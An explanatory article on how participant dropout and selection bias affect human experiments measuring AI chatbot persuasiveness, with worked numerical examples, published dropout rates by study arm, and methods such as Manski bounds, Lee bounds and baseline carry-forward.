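# Attrition and selection bias in human studies of AI persuasiveness

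## How AI persuasion is measured, and where participants are lost

In human studies of AI persuasiveness, people talk with an AI model, usually a chatbot, and researchers measure how much the conversation changes their opinions. Governments and AI developers both run these experiments. The UK AI Security Institute has run some of the largest. Google DeepMind published results of this kind with its Gemini 3 model and later described the methods in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). Like most experiments on volunteers, these studies lose some participants before the end. *Attrition* is the loss of participants after they have been randomly assigned to a treatment, which leaves their final answers unknown. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when the people whose answers count differ systematically from the people they are compared with,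 or from the wider population to which readers apply the result.

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. They define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, and deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. Ratings taken before and after a conversation can show that an opinion changed but not how, so they cannot distinguish these kinds of influence. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" even where they had instructed the model to manipulate.

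### A typical experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the standard design on 76,977 adults in the UK. They recruited through Prolific, an online panel of people who have signed up to take paid studies. Recruits read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model, reported their age, education and politics, and wrote a few sentences on the one thing they would change about the world. GPT-4 graded that answer 0 or 1 for coherence, and people who scored 0 could not continue. Recruits also took an attention check, a long question about news habits containing an instruction to ignore the question and tick a particular answer.

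The software then picked a political stance at random, for example that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants answered three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100: how far they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. Once the second scale is reversed, 100 means full agreement and 0 means total opposition.

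The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to an *arm*, one of the groups the experiment compares. In the persuasion arms, participants chatted for two to ten turns with a language model instructed to argue for the stance. Control participants typically chatted with GPT-4o about something harmless, such as cats, dogs or working from home. The persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, so a person who ended the chat early but answered the closing questions does not count as missing. Participants in every arm then answered the same three questions again, explained any change of mind and read a debrief. In the first of the three experiments, the researchers also asked participants for another rating a month later.

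Studies include a control conversation because ratings can change without any persuasion. This problem is worst in studies that admit only people above some cut-off. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a study of belief in conspiracy theories, kept only participants whose first rating was 50 or higher. Some of them reach that cut-off by chance and give a lower second rating whatever happens in between, an effect known as regression to the mean. The same effect occurs in the control group, so comparing the two groups cancels it out.

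The meaning of a persuasion effect also depends on the control condition. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, control participants turned over information cards that favoured one option. The effect is therefore what a conversation adds to reading slanted information, and it is not directly comparable with an effect measured against a control group that chatted about cats.

Researchers usually report the mean second rating in the AI arm minus the mean second rating in the control arm. On a 0 to 100 scale, they call the unit a percentage point, so readers may mistake the effect for the percentage of people who changed sides. An effect of 10 points could mean that every participant moved by 10 points, or that a tenth of them moved by 100 and the rest did not move. The average persuasive condition in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinion by 9.4 points.

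Other studies divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their mean, and report the result as *d*. With a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 10 points is a *d* of 0.4. But *d* depends on who is in the sample. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 20, the same effect is a *d* of 0.5. A study that admits only people who answer above 50 will tend to have a narrow spread of answers, so its *d* can be larger than another study's even if its participants changed their answers by no more points.

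### What the difference in means estimates

Each participant has two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is the second rating she would give after the AI conversation, and Y(0) is the one she would give after the control chat. The effect of the AI on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because she goes through only one of the two arms. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) likens it to missing data. Even with no dropouts, an experiment reveals only half of the potential outcomes, and attrition reduces that share further.

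What an experiment can recover is an average. The *average treatment effect* is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the mean over some defined group of people. It is the mean difference in outcome if everyone in the group had the AI conversation rather than the control chat. The right-hand side is the useful one. Researchers never need both ratings from the same person, only the average Y(1) and the average Y(0) for the same group.

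Let D be 1 for participants in the AI arm and 0 for those in the control arm. The two observed means then give

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]

which in general is not the average treatment effect, because the people with D = 1 may be a different sort from the people with D = 0. If a coin toss sets D, they are not. The coin knows nothing about anyone's stubbornness, politics or mood, or about traits that no questionnaire covers. So E[Y(1) | D = 1] equals E[Y(1)], E[Y(0) | D = 0] equals E[Y(0)], and the simple difference in means is an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect, off only by the luck of the draw. (The argument also needs one participant's arm to leave other participants' answers alone, and each arm to be a well-defined treatment.)

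A simulation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows how much random assignment matters. It has 500 patients and a treatment that is harmful on average, with an effect of about −0.5. A doctor who knows each patient's individual effect, and treats only those the treatment will not harm, gets a difference in means of +2.17. A doctor who tosses a coin gets −0.55, close to the true average effect. Participants who decide whether to stay in a study are a little like the first doctor, because they know something about how they respond to being argued with.

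### One group of recruits, followed to the end

The numbers below are invented. The table starts with 10,000 panel members who could have joined a study.

| Point of loss | Who goes | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| Not joining | 7,600 ignore the advertisement | 2,400 |
| Screening | 400 fail the writing test or give up during the opening questions | 2,000 |
| *Random assignment* | nobody | 1,000 AI, 1,000 control |
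| Quitting | 60 leave the AI arm and 20 the control arm before the second rating | 940 AI, 980 control |
| Exclusion by the analyst | 40 from the AI arm, 10 from the control arm | 900 AI, 970 control |
| Missing the follow-up | 270 from each arm | 630 AI, 700 control |

By far the largest losses happen before assignment. The two arms still resemble each other, because the remaining participants are assigned at random, but the result describes a smaller and possibly different group of people. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 panel members reach assignment, and the AI would move them by 10 points on average but the other 8,000 by only 4. The experiment's estimate of 10 points would be correct for the people in it. The average effect across the whole panel would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4, or 5.2 points, and researchers could not discover this by being more careful after assignment.

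Losses after assignment also change whom the result is about, and they can make the comparison itself unfair. Let R(1) be 1 if a person would give a second rating when assigned to the AI arm, and R(0) the same for the control arm. The analyst's difference in means now estimates

E[Y(1) | R(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | R(0) = 1]

and the two conditions pick out two different sets of people. The coin decided who went into which arm. It did not decide who stayed.

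Suppose the AI changes nobody's mind, and each arm would average 50 if everyone answered. Of the 1,000 people in the AI arm, 60 quit, and they are firm opponents of the stance who would have averaged 20. The 20 who quit the control arm are typical, so its average stays at 50. The 940 who remain in the AI arm average (1,000 × 50 − 60 × 20) / 940, or 51.9, so the study measures a 1.9-point effect when the true effect is zero. Adjusting for the first rating, as Hackenburg and colleagues do, would largely correct this bias, because the opponents' first ratings were already low. It would not correct the bias if the people who quit had ordinary first ratings and left because the chatbot was turning them against the policy.

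Excluding participants during analysis can bias results in the same way as dropout, even though it looks like routine data cleaning. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, removed people for failing a second attention check, not responding to the voice agent, having missing transcripts and, in one case, having a very short and incoherent conversation. A control task that is easier to sit through leads to fewer such exclusions, which can make the remaining groups less comparable.

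Excluding participants can bias a study's results if the treatment could have affected the reason for exclusion, regardless of when the analyst removes the data. Costello and colleagues dropped participants who described no conspiracy belief, but they judged this from answers given before the AI conversation. The total loss in a study is therefore a poor guide to the risk of bias. Their first experiment went from 3,988 raw entries to 1,290 analysed participants, but only 38 of the 2,698 losses were due to a missing second rating.

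*A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023) separates losses before treatment from losses after it, rather than dividing them at assignment, and calls both "attrition". Assignment and treatment usually happen at almost the same time, but not when participants have to wait. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants assigned to a human persuader could start the chat only when one was free, while an AI persuader was always available. Assignment is the safer dividing line because a person who gives up in the queue has seen no argument, but the arm they were assigned to has already influenced who remains.

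### Whom an estimate describes

Every average treatment effect belongs to a group, and the same experiment can yield different numbers for different groups.

The natural group to analyse is everyone randomised, the 2,000 people in the example. Random assignment protects the comparison between arms in this full group. An intention-to-treat analysis aims to make this comparison, grouping people by the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they took the treatment. But it needs an outcome for all 2,000, including the 80 who quit and the 50 whom the analyst removed.

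*Always-responders* are people who would report an outcome in either arm, so R(1) and R(0) are both 1. Lo and colleagues distinguish them from people who never respond, people who respond only if treated, and people who respond only if untreated. Researchers observe only one of R(1) and R(0) for each person, so they cannot classify individuals with certainty, but the response rates limit the share of each type. If 94% respond in the AI arm and 98% in the control arm, always-responders make up between 92% and 94% of the sample, ignoring chance variation. *Lee bounds* use these rates to give a range for the effect among always-responders. The raw difference in means does not measure this effect, because each arm's respondents may include people who would not have responded in the other arm. Lo and colleagues warn that when attrition is heavy, even a correct estimate for always-responders is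 likely to mislead anyone who wants the effect in the whole sample.

A third group is the people who take up the treatment when offered it. Someone assigned to the AI arm who never opens the chat window still counts as randomised and may well complete the second rating, but their data don't show how the conversation affects people who have it. The effect among people who take part can be considerably larger than the effect of being offered the conversation.

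Readers usually have the general public in mind. That group includes the 7,600 people who scrolled past the advertisement, everyone who has never signed up for a panel, and people who would talk politics with a chatbot only if paid. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently.

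## When more people quit the AI conversation than the control task

A participant in the AI arm may spend ten minutes replying to a chatbot that disagrees with her, while a control participant watches a short video. If more people quit the conversation than the video, or if different kinds of people quit each, the experiment has *differential attrition*. This can create an apparent effect, hide a real one, or make a real one look larger or smaller.

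### Why the arms lose different people

Conversations take more effort than most control tasks. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI persuaders with a campaign video and with a placebo, usually a 30-second video unrelated to politics. In the median chat of the first experiment, the participant typed 68 words and the chatbot produced 614. Between 1.4% and 2.0% of participants in each AI arm gave no final answer, compared with 0.4% in the campaign video arm and 0.25% in the placebo arm.

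The gap in effort is wider in *The AI's Poker Face*. Participants in its three AI arms talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for ten minutes on average, while control participants recorded a brief statement of their own views. The analysis covers 616 people and 452 conversations, which leaves 164 people in the control arm and an average of 151 in each AI arm. Heavier losses from the AI arms would produce a difference in that direction, but chance could too. If the researchers assigned people to the four arms with equal probability, the control arm would fairly often end up that much larger by chance alone.

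Researchers can narrow the gap in effort by giving control participants a chat too, as Costello and colleagues did in their second experiment. They had 354 people begin a conversation with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Another 208 began a chat on a neutral subject, and 367 received a single AI-written message arguing against their theory. In the debunking group, 5.1% left before the final rating, compared with 2.4% in the neutral chat group and 0.8% in the single-message group.

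Faulty software explains part of this. For eight of the 26 people who left, the first request to the model had failed, so no AI message ever appeared. Excluding everyone who had such a failure, the attrition rates were 3.7% for the debunking conversation, 1.0% for the neutral chat and 0.8% for the single message. Arguing with an AI in a live conversation therefore seems to have made people leave, while chatting or reading a counterargument alone seems to have made few leave, but this is based on 13, two and three departures, respectively. The counts imply that the failure also affected four people in the single-message arm, all of whom finished the study, whereas all eight people affected in the two chat arms left.

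A technical fault does not bias the comparison if it affects people regardless of who they are. Lo and colleagues therefore separate problems with the delivery of a treatment from problems with its content. In one of their invented datasets, a block of participants with consecutive numbers is missing from the treatment arm, which suggests a temporary glitch. A chat window that fails mainly on old phones can bias the comparison, because their owners may differ from everyone else in age or income. Costello and colleagues excluded people on mobile devices because their chat did not display reliably there. In the second experiment, this removed 483 of 2,082 people at the outset, which protected the comparison between arms but narrowed the sample.

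Some people leave because they dislike the treatment. Lo and colleagues give the example of an experiment on sadness and political beliefs in which only one arm has to imagine a distressing event. Arguing with a chatbot may also be unpleasant, and more so on some subjects than on others. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) used the same model for three issues in its second experiment. The study lost 0.9% of participants when the chatbot argued against a higher minimum wage, 1.4% when it argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, and 2.9% when it argued that transgender people should be able to use the restroom that matches the gender they live as. Campaign videos for the same three positions lost at most 0.3%.

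Whether the chatbot claims to be an AI or a human may also affect attrition. In two arms of the first of the 2025 experiments, the chatbot argued for in-state tuition. About 10 participants (0.8%) quit when it introduced itself as an AI, and about 29 (2.3%) quit when it posed as a human. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Perhaps participants distrusted a supposed human who wrote like a machine, but the experiment did not test why they left.

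Dull or incoherent output was a more plausible cause of dropout a few years ago. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, tested 24 models of very different sizes on 25,982 Americans, most of whom read a single message of about 150 to 250 words. The smaller models were less reliable at writing coherently and staying on topic, and the models that did worst at this had no detectable persuasive effect. People have little reason to continue after reading a garbled message, so an experiment like this could lose more of them from the arms with the weakest models.

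The leading models of 2024 already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, and participant dropout with their successors does not consistently track persuasiveness. In the first of the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the most persuasive model, Claude, lost the most participants, while in the second the highest dropout was with Grok, the least persuasive.

### Who leaves matters as well as how many

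In this invented example, each arm starts with 1,000 people. Half are open to persuasion. They start at 60 on the 0 to 100 scale, and the AI raises their ratings by 16 points. The other half are resistant. They start at 40, and the AI doesn't change their ratings. The control task doesn't change anyone's rating. If everyone finishes, the AI arm averages 58 and the control arm 50, so the true average effect is 8 points.

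Now suppose that 100 resistant people get tired of the argument and quit the AI conversation. The 500 open and 400 resistant people who remain in that arm average

(500 × 76 + 400 × 40) / 900 = 60.0

and the raw difference between the arms is 10.0 points.

Comparing changes instead of final ratings removes only part of this error. The people who remain in the AI arm started at an average of 51.1, so they moved by 8.9 points, while the control arm did not move. Subtracting the first rating corrects for the quitters' lower starting ratings, but not for the fact that the AI would not have moved them. A regression that adjusts for the first rating, with the same slope in both arms, gives 8.5 points, which is closer but still too high.

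In this example, the first rating is enough to identify who is resistant, so an analyst could recover the true 8 points by estimating the effect separately for people who started at 60 and people who started at 40, then averaging the two. But real people with the same first rating differ in how persuadable they are. If all 2,000 had started at 50, the remaining members of the AI arm would average 58.9, and adjusting for the first rating could not bring the estimate down from 8.9 to 8.

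The table varies who quits.

| Who quits | Dropout, AI / control | Mean second rating, AI / control | Raw difference | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% / 0% | 58.0 / 50.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 100 resistant people from the AI arm | 10% / 0% | 60.0 / 50.0 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 100 resistant people from the AI arm, 100 open people from the control arm | 10% / 10% | 60.0 / 48.9 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
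| 100 resistant people from each arm | 10% / 10% | 60.0 / 51.1 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 50 open and 50 resistant people from the AI arm | 10% / 0% | 58.0 / 50.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Equal dropout can bias an estimate more than unequal dropout. If resistant people leave the AI arm because they hate the argument, and open-minded people leave the control arm because a chat about cats bores them, both arms lose 10% of their participants and the raw difference is off by 3.1 points. If a server fault removes open-minded and resistant people from the AI arm at the same rate, dropout is unequal but the estimate is still right. If the same kind of person leaves both arms in the same numbers, the comparison is fair, but 8.9 points is the effect among people who stay, not among everyone assigned.

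A short formula covers all of these cases. Let a₁ be the share of the AI arm that leaves, S₁ the mean second rating of those who stay, and L₁ the mean that the leavers would have given. Let a₀, S₀ and L₀ be the same quantities for the control arm. The error in the raw difference is

a₁(S₁ − L₁) − a₀(S₀ − L₀)

When 100 resistant people leave only the AI arm, this is 0.1 × (60 − 40), or 2 points. Researchers know a₁, S₁, a₀ and S₀, but not L₁ or L₀, because the leavers never answered.

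Low dropout is reassuring because the unknown gap is then multiplied by a small number. If 2% of the AI arm leave, nobody leaves the control arm, and the leavers would have averaged 30 points below the stayers, the error is 0.6 points. If 10% leave, it is 3 points, about a third of the average persuasive effect Hackenburg and colleagues found in their large UK experiments of 2025.

### Published dropout rates

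In two recent papers, all participants were assigned to talk to a persuasive chatbot, and the treatment was what they were told beforehand. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showed some participants a card stating that they were about to talk to an AI, and others a longer card that also revealed the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some participants a general warning that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate. In their second experiment, another arm got this warning and was also told which way the chatbot would argue.

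The table gives the share of participants in each arm who left before the end of the session or gave no final rating. The p-values come from the papers' own tests for a difference between arms.

| Experiment | Arms with a persuasive AI chat | Other arms | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, first | Says it is an AI 0.8%; poses as a human 2.3% | Human video 0.5%; placebo 0.2% | – |
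| Chen and colleagues, 2025, second | Minimum wage 0.9%; tuition 1.4%; transgender rights 2.9% | Human videos 0% to 0.3%; placebo 0.1% | – |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026, first | Four models, 1.4% to 2.0% | Human video 0.4%; placebo 0.25% | – |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026, second | Four models, 2.7% to 3.2% | – | – |
| Costello and colleagues, first | Eight versions, 1.4% to 4.1% | None | p = 0.774 |
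| Costello and colleagues, second | Debunking chat 5.1% | Neutral chat 2.4%; single message 0.8% | p = 0.002 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No card 6.3%; AI card 8.2%; AI and intent card 8.1% | None | p = 0.394 |
| Orchinik and Rand, first | No warning 1.2%; general warning 0.9% | None | p above 0.20 |
| Orchinik and Rand, second | No warning 7.9%; general warning 10.3%; specific warning 11.6% | None | p = 0.064 for the specific warning |

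When the control task is a short video, the AI arms lose several times as many people as the control arm, but so few in total that the resulting bias is limited. In the first of the 2026 experiments, AI conversations raised the share of people supporting in-state tuition by 20 percentage points, which is more than missing answers from 2% of an arm could explain.

Including a chat in every arm does not guarantee low overall attrition. Orchinik and Rand lost about 1% of participants after assignment in their first experiment and 10% in their second, although they recruited from the same panel. The experiments used different models and topics, so the increase has no single obvious cause.

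It is also hard to know which way such losses would bias the result, because the same dropout rates could accompany a bias in either direction. Orchinik and Rand found that warnings cut the chatbot's influence by about half. If a warning drives away the people most inclined to resist, those who remain in the warned arm are unusually persuadable, and the experiment understates how much the warning protects people. If it drives away trusting people instead, the experiment overstates the protection.

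### The limits of testing for a difference in dropout

Researchers usually check for differential attrition by testing whether dropout rates differ between arms. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the underlying rates were the same. By convention, a p-value above 0.05 is not significant. Costello and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.774 and concluded that differential attrition "is not a concern" in their first experiment.

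The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Only 38 people dropped out across eight arms, and a test on so few dropouts would miss many differences that matter. The standard conversation lost 12 of 345 people (3.5%), and the version with short AI replies lost 2 of 139 (1.4%). A 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with equal dropout and also with the standard conversation driving away several more people in every hundred.

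In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of participants dropped out without a warning and 11.6% with the specific warning, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.064). With about 450 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to nearly 8 percentage points. The risk of bias does not change abruptly at the 0.05 threshold. When Orchinik and Rand repeated their combined analysis without the specific-warning arm, the estimated reduction in persuasion moved only from 48% to 46%, so their finding does not depend on that arm. But this check provides no information about the people who left the other arms, including the 10.3% who left after the general warning.

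Very large samples create the opposite problem, because even a small difference in dropout can be statistically significant. The first of the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues had about 8,000 people in its AI arms and 4,000 in its placebo arm. At that size, a dropout gap of just over one percentage point is far larger than chance would explain, even though it can shift the result only slightly.

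More fundamentally, the test compares only how many people left each arm, not which people left. In the worked example, 100 resistant people leave the AI arm and 100 open people leave the control arm. Dropout is exactly 10% in both arms, so no test of dropout rates could detect the resulting 3.1-point error.

Researchers can also compare the people who remain in each arm. Chen and colleagues did this in the first of their 2025 experiments and found no significant imbalance on 14 traits and opinions measured before treatment. This is better evidence than equal dropout rates, but it covers only what the researchers measured, and it can miss small gaps. In the worked example, the departure of 100 resistant people raises the AI arm's average first rating from 50 to 51.1. If first ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, close to the 25.7 that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recorded, a 1.1-point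 gap between groups of 900 and 1,000 people would have a p-value of about 0.33. Most researchers would declare those groups balanced.

Lo and colleagues recommend plotting dropout question by question for each arm. A sudden loss in one arm when the treatment begins suggests that the treatment caused it, whereas a gradual loss from every arm more likely means the survey is too long. They also suggest asking pilot participants why they wanted to leave, which is the most direct way to learn whether a chat was tedious, broken or offensive.

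### Where the count begins

A dropout rate also depends on whom the researchers count as having started. They might count everyone they randomised, everyone who began the chat or everyone who reached a particular page.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr counted dropout from the page that introduced the policy issue, because they judged that treatment-related dropout could plausibly start there. By that count, the arms with a card lost about 8% and the arm without one lost 6.3%. A second calculation, from their page-by-page figures, gives a loss of 3.3% among people who reached a card (34 of 1,025) and 4.0% among people in the arm without a card who got past the instructions (21 of 530).

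The arms with a card lost more people counting from the policy page, but slightly fewer counting from the point where the arms diverge. The extra departures happened before those participants saw a card, so the cards cannot have caused them. Only five people, 0.5% of those who reached a card, quit while it was on the screen.

Starting the attrition count late works here because every arm had the same experience up to the card, but it can mislead when the arms differ earlier. For example, if some participants must wait for a human persuader, a count that starts at the first message leaves out everyone who gave up waiting.

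When calculating dropout, Costello and colleagues counted only people who had passed every earlier filter and begun the treatment. In the early hours of their first experiment, the software that judged whether a participant had described a conspiracy theory failed in two of the arms. The researchers later classified most of the affected answers but excluded 47 people whose answers were never classified. The experiment's dropout rate of 2.9% counts 38 people and leaves out these 47. Many of the 47 might have been ineligible anyway, but all came from the same two arms.

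Lo and colleagues note that some survey companies hand over only completed responses, so researchers cannot count the people who started and left or calculate an attrition rate. Lo and colleagues advise researchers to negotiate in advance for at least basic information about those people.

### How often researchers report attrition

Experimenters in political science often say nothing about attrition. Lo and colleagues read all 131 experimental articles that the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published from 2014 to 2021 and found that 78, or 60%, never mention it. Another 33 report that some participants dropped out, but only three of those clearly analyse and account for the losses. The journal specialises in experiments and has published standards for reporting attrition, so Lo and colleagues suspect that reporting is worse elsewhere.

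Of the 78 articles that do not mention attrition, 58 describe survey experiments, the type of study closest to most research on AI persuasion. The omission matters less for laboratory studies, where walking out is awkward and typically nobody drops out, than for online studies, where participants can leave by closing a browser tab.

The AI persuasion experiments in the table do better than this, since their authors published dropout rates by arm, mostly in appendices. The reporting still has gaps. For their second 2026 experiment, Chen and colleagues list rates for the four AI models but not for the placebo arm, so readers cannot compare dropout between the AI models and the placebo. The table is also a selective sample, because it can include only experiments whose authors counted the people who left.

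## Estimating the effect when outcomes are missing

When participants leave a study without giving an answer, researchers can calculate how far the missing answers could shift the result, or fill in those answers using an assumption about the people who left. In practice, they mostly use four methods, which do not all estimate the effect for the same group of people.

The earlier worked example, in which 100 resistant people quit an AI arm of 1,000, is a useful test because we know the true effect is 8 points. The people who stay average 60, and the control arm averages 50.

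### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach is to allow each missing answer to take any value on the scale, here 0 to 100. To find the smallest possible effect, analysts assign 0 to everyone who left the AI arm and 100 to everyone who left the control arm. To find the largest, they do the reverse. Lo and colleagues call the two results extreme value bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski.

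As before, a₁ and a₀ are the shares missing from the AI and control arms, and S₁ and S₀ are the mean second ratings of those who stayed. On a 0 to 100 scale,

smallest effect = (1 − a₁)S₁ − (1 − a₀)S₀ − 100a₀

largest effect = (1 − a₁)S₁ − (1 − a₀)S₀ + 100a₁

The range is 100(a₁ + a₀) points wide, which is the length of the scale times the sum of the two missing shares. If 5% of each arm is missing, the range is 10 points wide, and recruiting more people does not narrow it.

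In the example, the AI arm would average 54 if all 100 leavers had answered 0, and 64 if they had all answered 100. The control arm lost nobody and averages 50, so the effect lies between 4 and 14 points. That range must contain the true effect of 8 points because the analyst has assumed nothing about why people left.

When both arms lose the same share of participants, a, the bounds become (1 − a)(S₁ − S₀) ± 100a, and both are above zero only if the observed difference exceeds 100a / (1 − a). With 5% missing from each arm, the difference must exceed 5.3 points. The average persuasive effect of 9.4 points in the large UK experiments of 2025 would be above this threshold if each arm had lost less than about 8.6%.

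These calculations leave out sampling error, which would widen the range further. They also need a scale with fixed ends, so they do not work for an outcome such as a donation with no upper limit. The main weakness is that the extreme cases are hard to believe. The bottom of the range in the example requires 100 people who started at 40 to finish at total opposition. An analyst who assumes that leavers would have averaged between 20 and 80 gets a range of 6 to 12 points, but has to justify those limits.

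### Lee bounds

The economist David Lee published a method in 2009 that often gives a much narrower range, but it requires an extra assumption and its result describes a different group of people.

The analyst first calculates the share of each arm that gave an outcome. Suppose the control arm kept more people. Its respondents then include some who would have quit if they had been in the AI arm, and these people make up a fraction

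q = 1 − (share responding in the AI arm / share responding in the control arm)

of the control respondents. Nobody can tell which respondents they are, so the analyst considers the two extremes. She removes the highest q of the control ratings and recalculates the difference in means, then restores them and removes the lowest q instead. The two differences are the Lee bounds. If the AI arm kept more people, she trims that arm instead.

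In the example, 90% of the AI arm and 100% of the control arm responded, so q is 10%. Removing the 100 highest control ratings lowers the control average to 48.9, and removing the 100 lowest raises it to 51.1. The AI arm averages 60, so the bounds on the effect are 8.9 and 11.1.

The method has worked correctly, but the true effect of 8 points falls outside this range because Lee bounds describe only always-responders. In the example, these are the 500 open and 400 resistant people per thousand who would sit through the AI conversation, and the AI moves them by 8.9 points on average. A reader who takes the bounds as a range for everyone randomised would wrongly conclude that the effect is at least 8.9 points.

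The extra assumption, called monotonicity, is that treatment affects staying in one direction only. If some people quit because of the AI conversation, then nobody can quit the control task who would have stayed for the AI. When this assumption fails, the bounds can be narrow and wrong. If 100 resistant people quit the AI arm and 100 open people quit the control arm, 90% of each arm remains, so q is zero and the analyst trims nothing. The bounds shrink to a single estimate, 11.1 points, while the always-responders (now 400 open and 400 resistant people per thousand) would move by 8.0.

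Monotonicity is hard to assume when one arm talks to an AI and the other to a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants in these experiments sometimes had to wait for a human partner. The first three experiments followed the standard design, in which participants talked by text with an AI or a human persuader about a UK policy position, while a control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

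The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policy positions and did about eight hours of paid research. Many returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their earlier conversations. Effects in the table are in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

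| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect against control | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

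The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6) when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

Attrition was between 3.5% and 5.0% and differed between arms in Studies 1 and 2. The Lee bounds on the AI's advantage stayed above zero. If assignment affected dropout in only one direction (monotonicity), unequal dropout does not explain the advantage among participants who would have responded in either arm.

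But the two kinds of conversation could easily drive away different people. The human debaters took about 95 seconds to send a 54-word reply, whereas the AI sent 294 words almost at once. An impatient participant might quit a conversation with a human but finish one with the AI, while someone who dislikes long messages might do the opposite.

Worst-case bounds avoid that problem. If each arm had lost 5.0% of its participants, a lead would need to exceed 5.3 points for the lower bound to be above zero. The leads over both groups of laypeople and over the canvassers exceed that threshold, but the leads over the debaters do not. At 3.5%, the threshold is 3.6 points, and every lead in the table exceeds it. The claim that AI beats elite debaters therefore depends a little more on which participants dropped out than the claim that it beats ordinary people.

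Hackenburg and colleagues also used an engagement screener, but they do not specify in their main text whether participants took it before or after assignment. If they took it after, people may have failed it at different rates in the AI and human arms, and Lee bounds computed only on those who passed would not account for that attrition.

Participants could also take part in several sessions, so later conversations came from people willing to return. The AI's advantage held in participants' first sessions, so this selection is less likely to explain the result.

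### Carrying the baseline forward

A simpler method is to use each leaver's first rating as their second. The analyst then compares everyone randomised, assuming that those who left would not have changed their answers.

Let C₁ and C₀ be the average change among those who stayed in the AI and control arms. When the arms start from the same average rating, the estimate is

(1 − a₁)C₁ − (1 − a₀)C₀

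In the example, people who stayed in the AI arm moved by 8.9 points, and the control arm did not move. Multiplying 8.9 by 0.9 gives 8.0, the true effect for everyone randomised. This works because the 100 resistant people who quit would have stayed at 40.

This method gives a biased estimate when the people who left would have changed their views, unless the changes in the two arms cancel out. If a₁ and a₀ are the shares of the AI and control arms who left, and c₁ and c₀ are the average changes those people would have shown, the estimate exceeds the true effect by a₀c₀ − a₁c₁. Suppose the 100 resistant people quit because the chatbot was annoying them, and would have finished at 30 instead of 40. The true effect is then 7.0 points, but the estimate is still 8.0. A backlash among people who quit is one of the harms a persuasion study might want to detect, and this method sets it to zero.

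The estimate can also be too low. If 100 open people had quit the AI arm because they felt their opinion shifting, the estimate would be 6.4 points, because it leaves out the 16 points by which each of them would have moved. A carried-forward baseline, which researchers sometimes regard as conservative, is conservative only if the people who left would, on balance, have moved in the direction the AI was arguing.

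Copying a participant's first rating in place of a missing second one causes another problem in studies that admit only people whose first rating is above a cut-off. Some of those ratings would have fallen the second time through regression to the mean, so the copied ratings tend to be too high. If the AI argues against the belief and more people drop out of the AI arm than the control arm, the effect looks smaller than it is.

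The analyst also treats the copied ratings as if participants had given them, so a standard confidence interval does not include the uncertainty about what those who dropped out would have answered.

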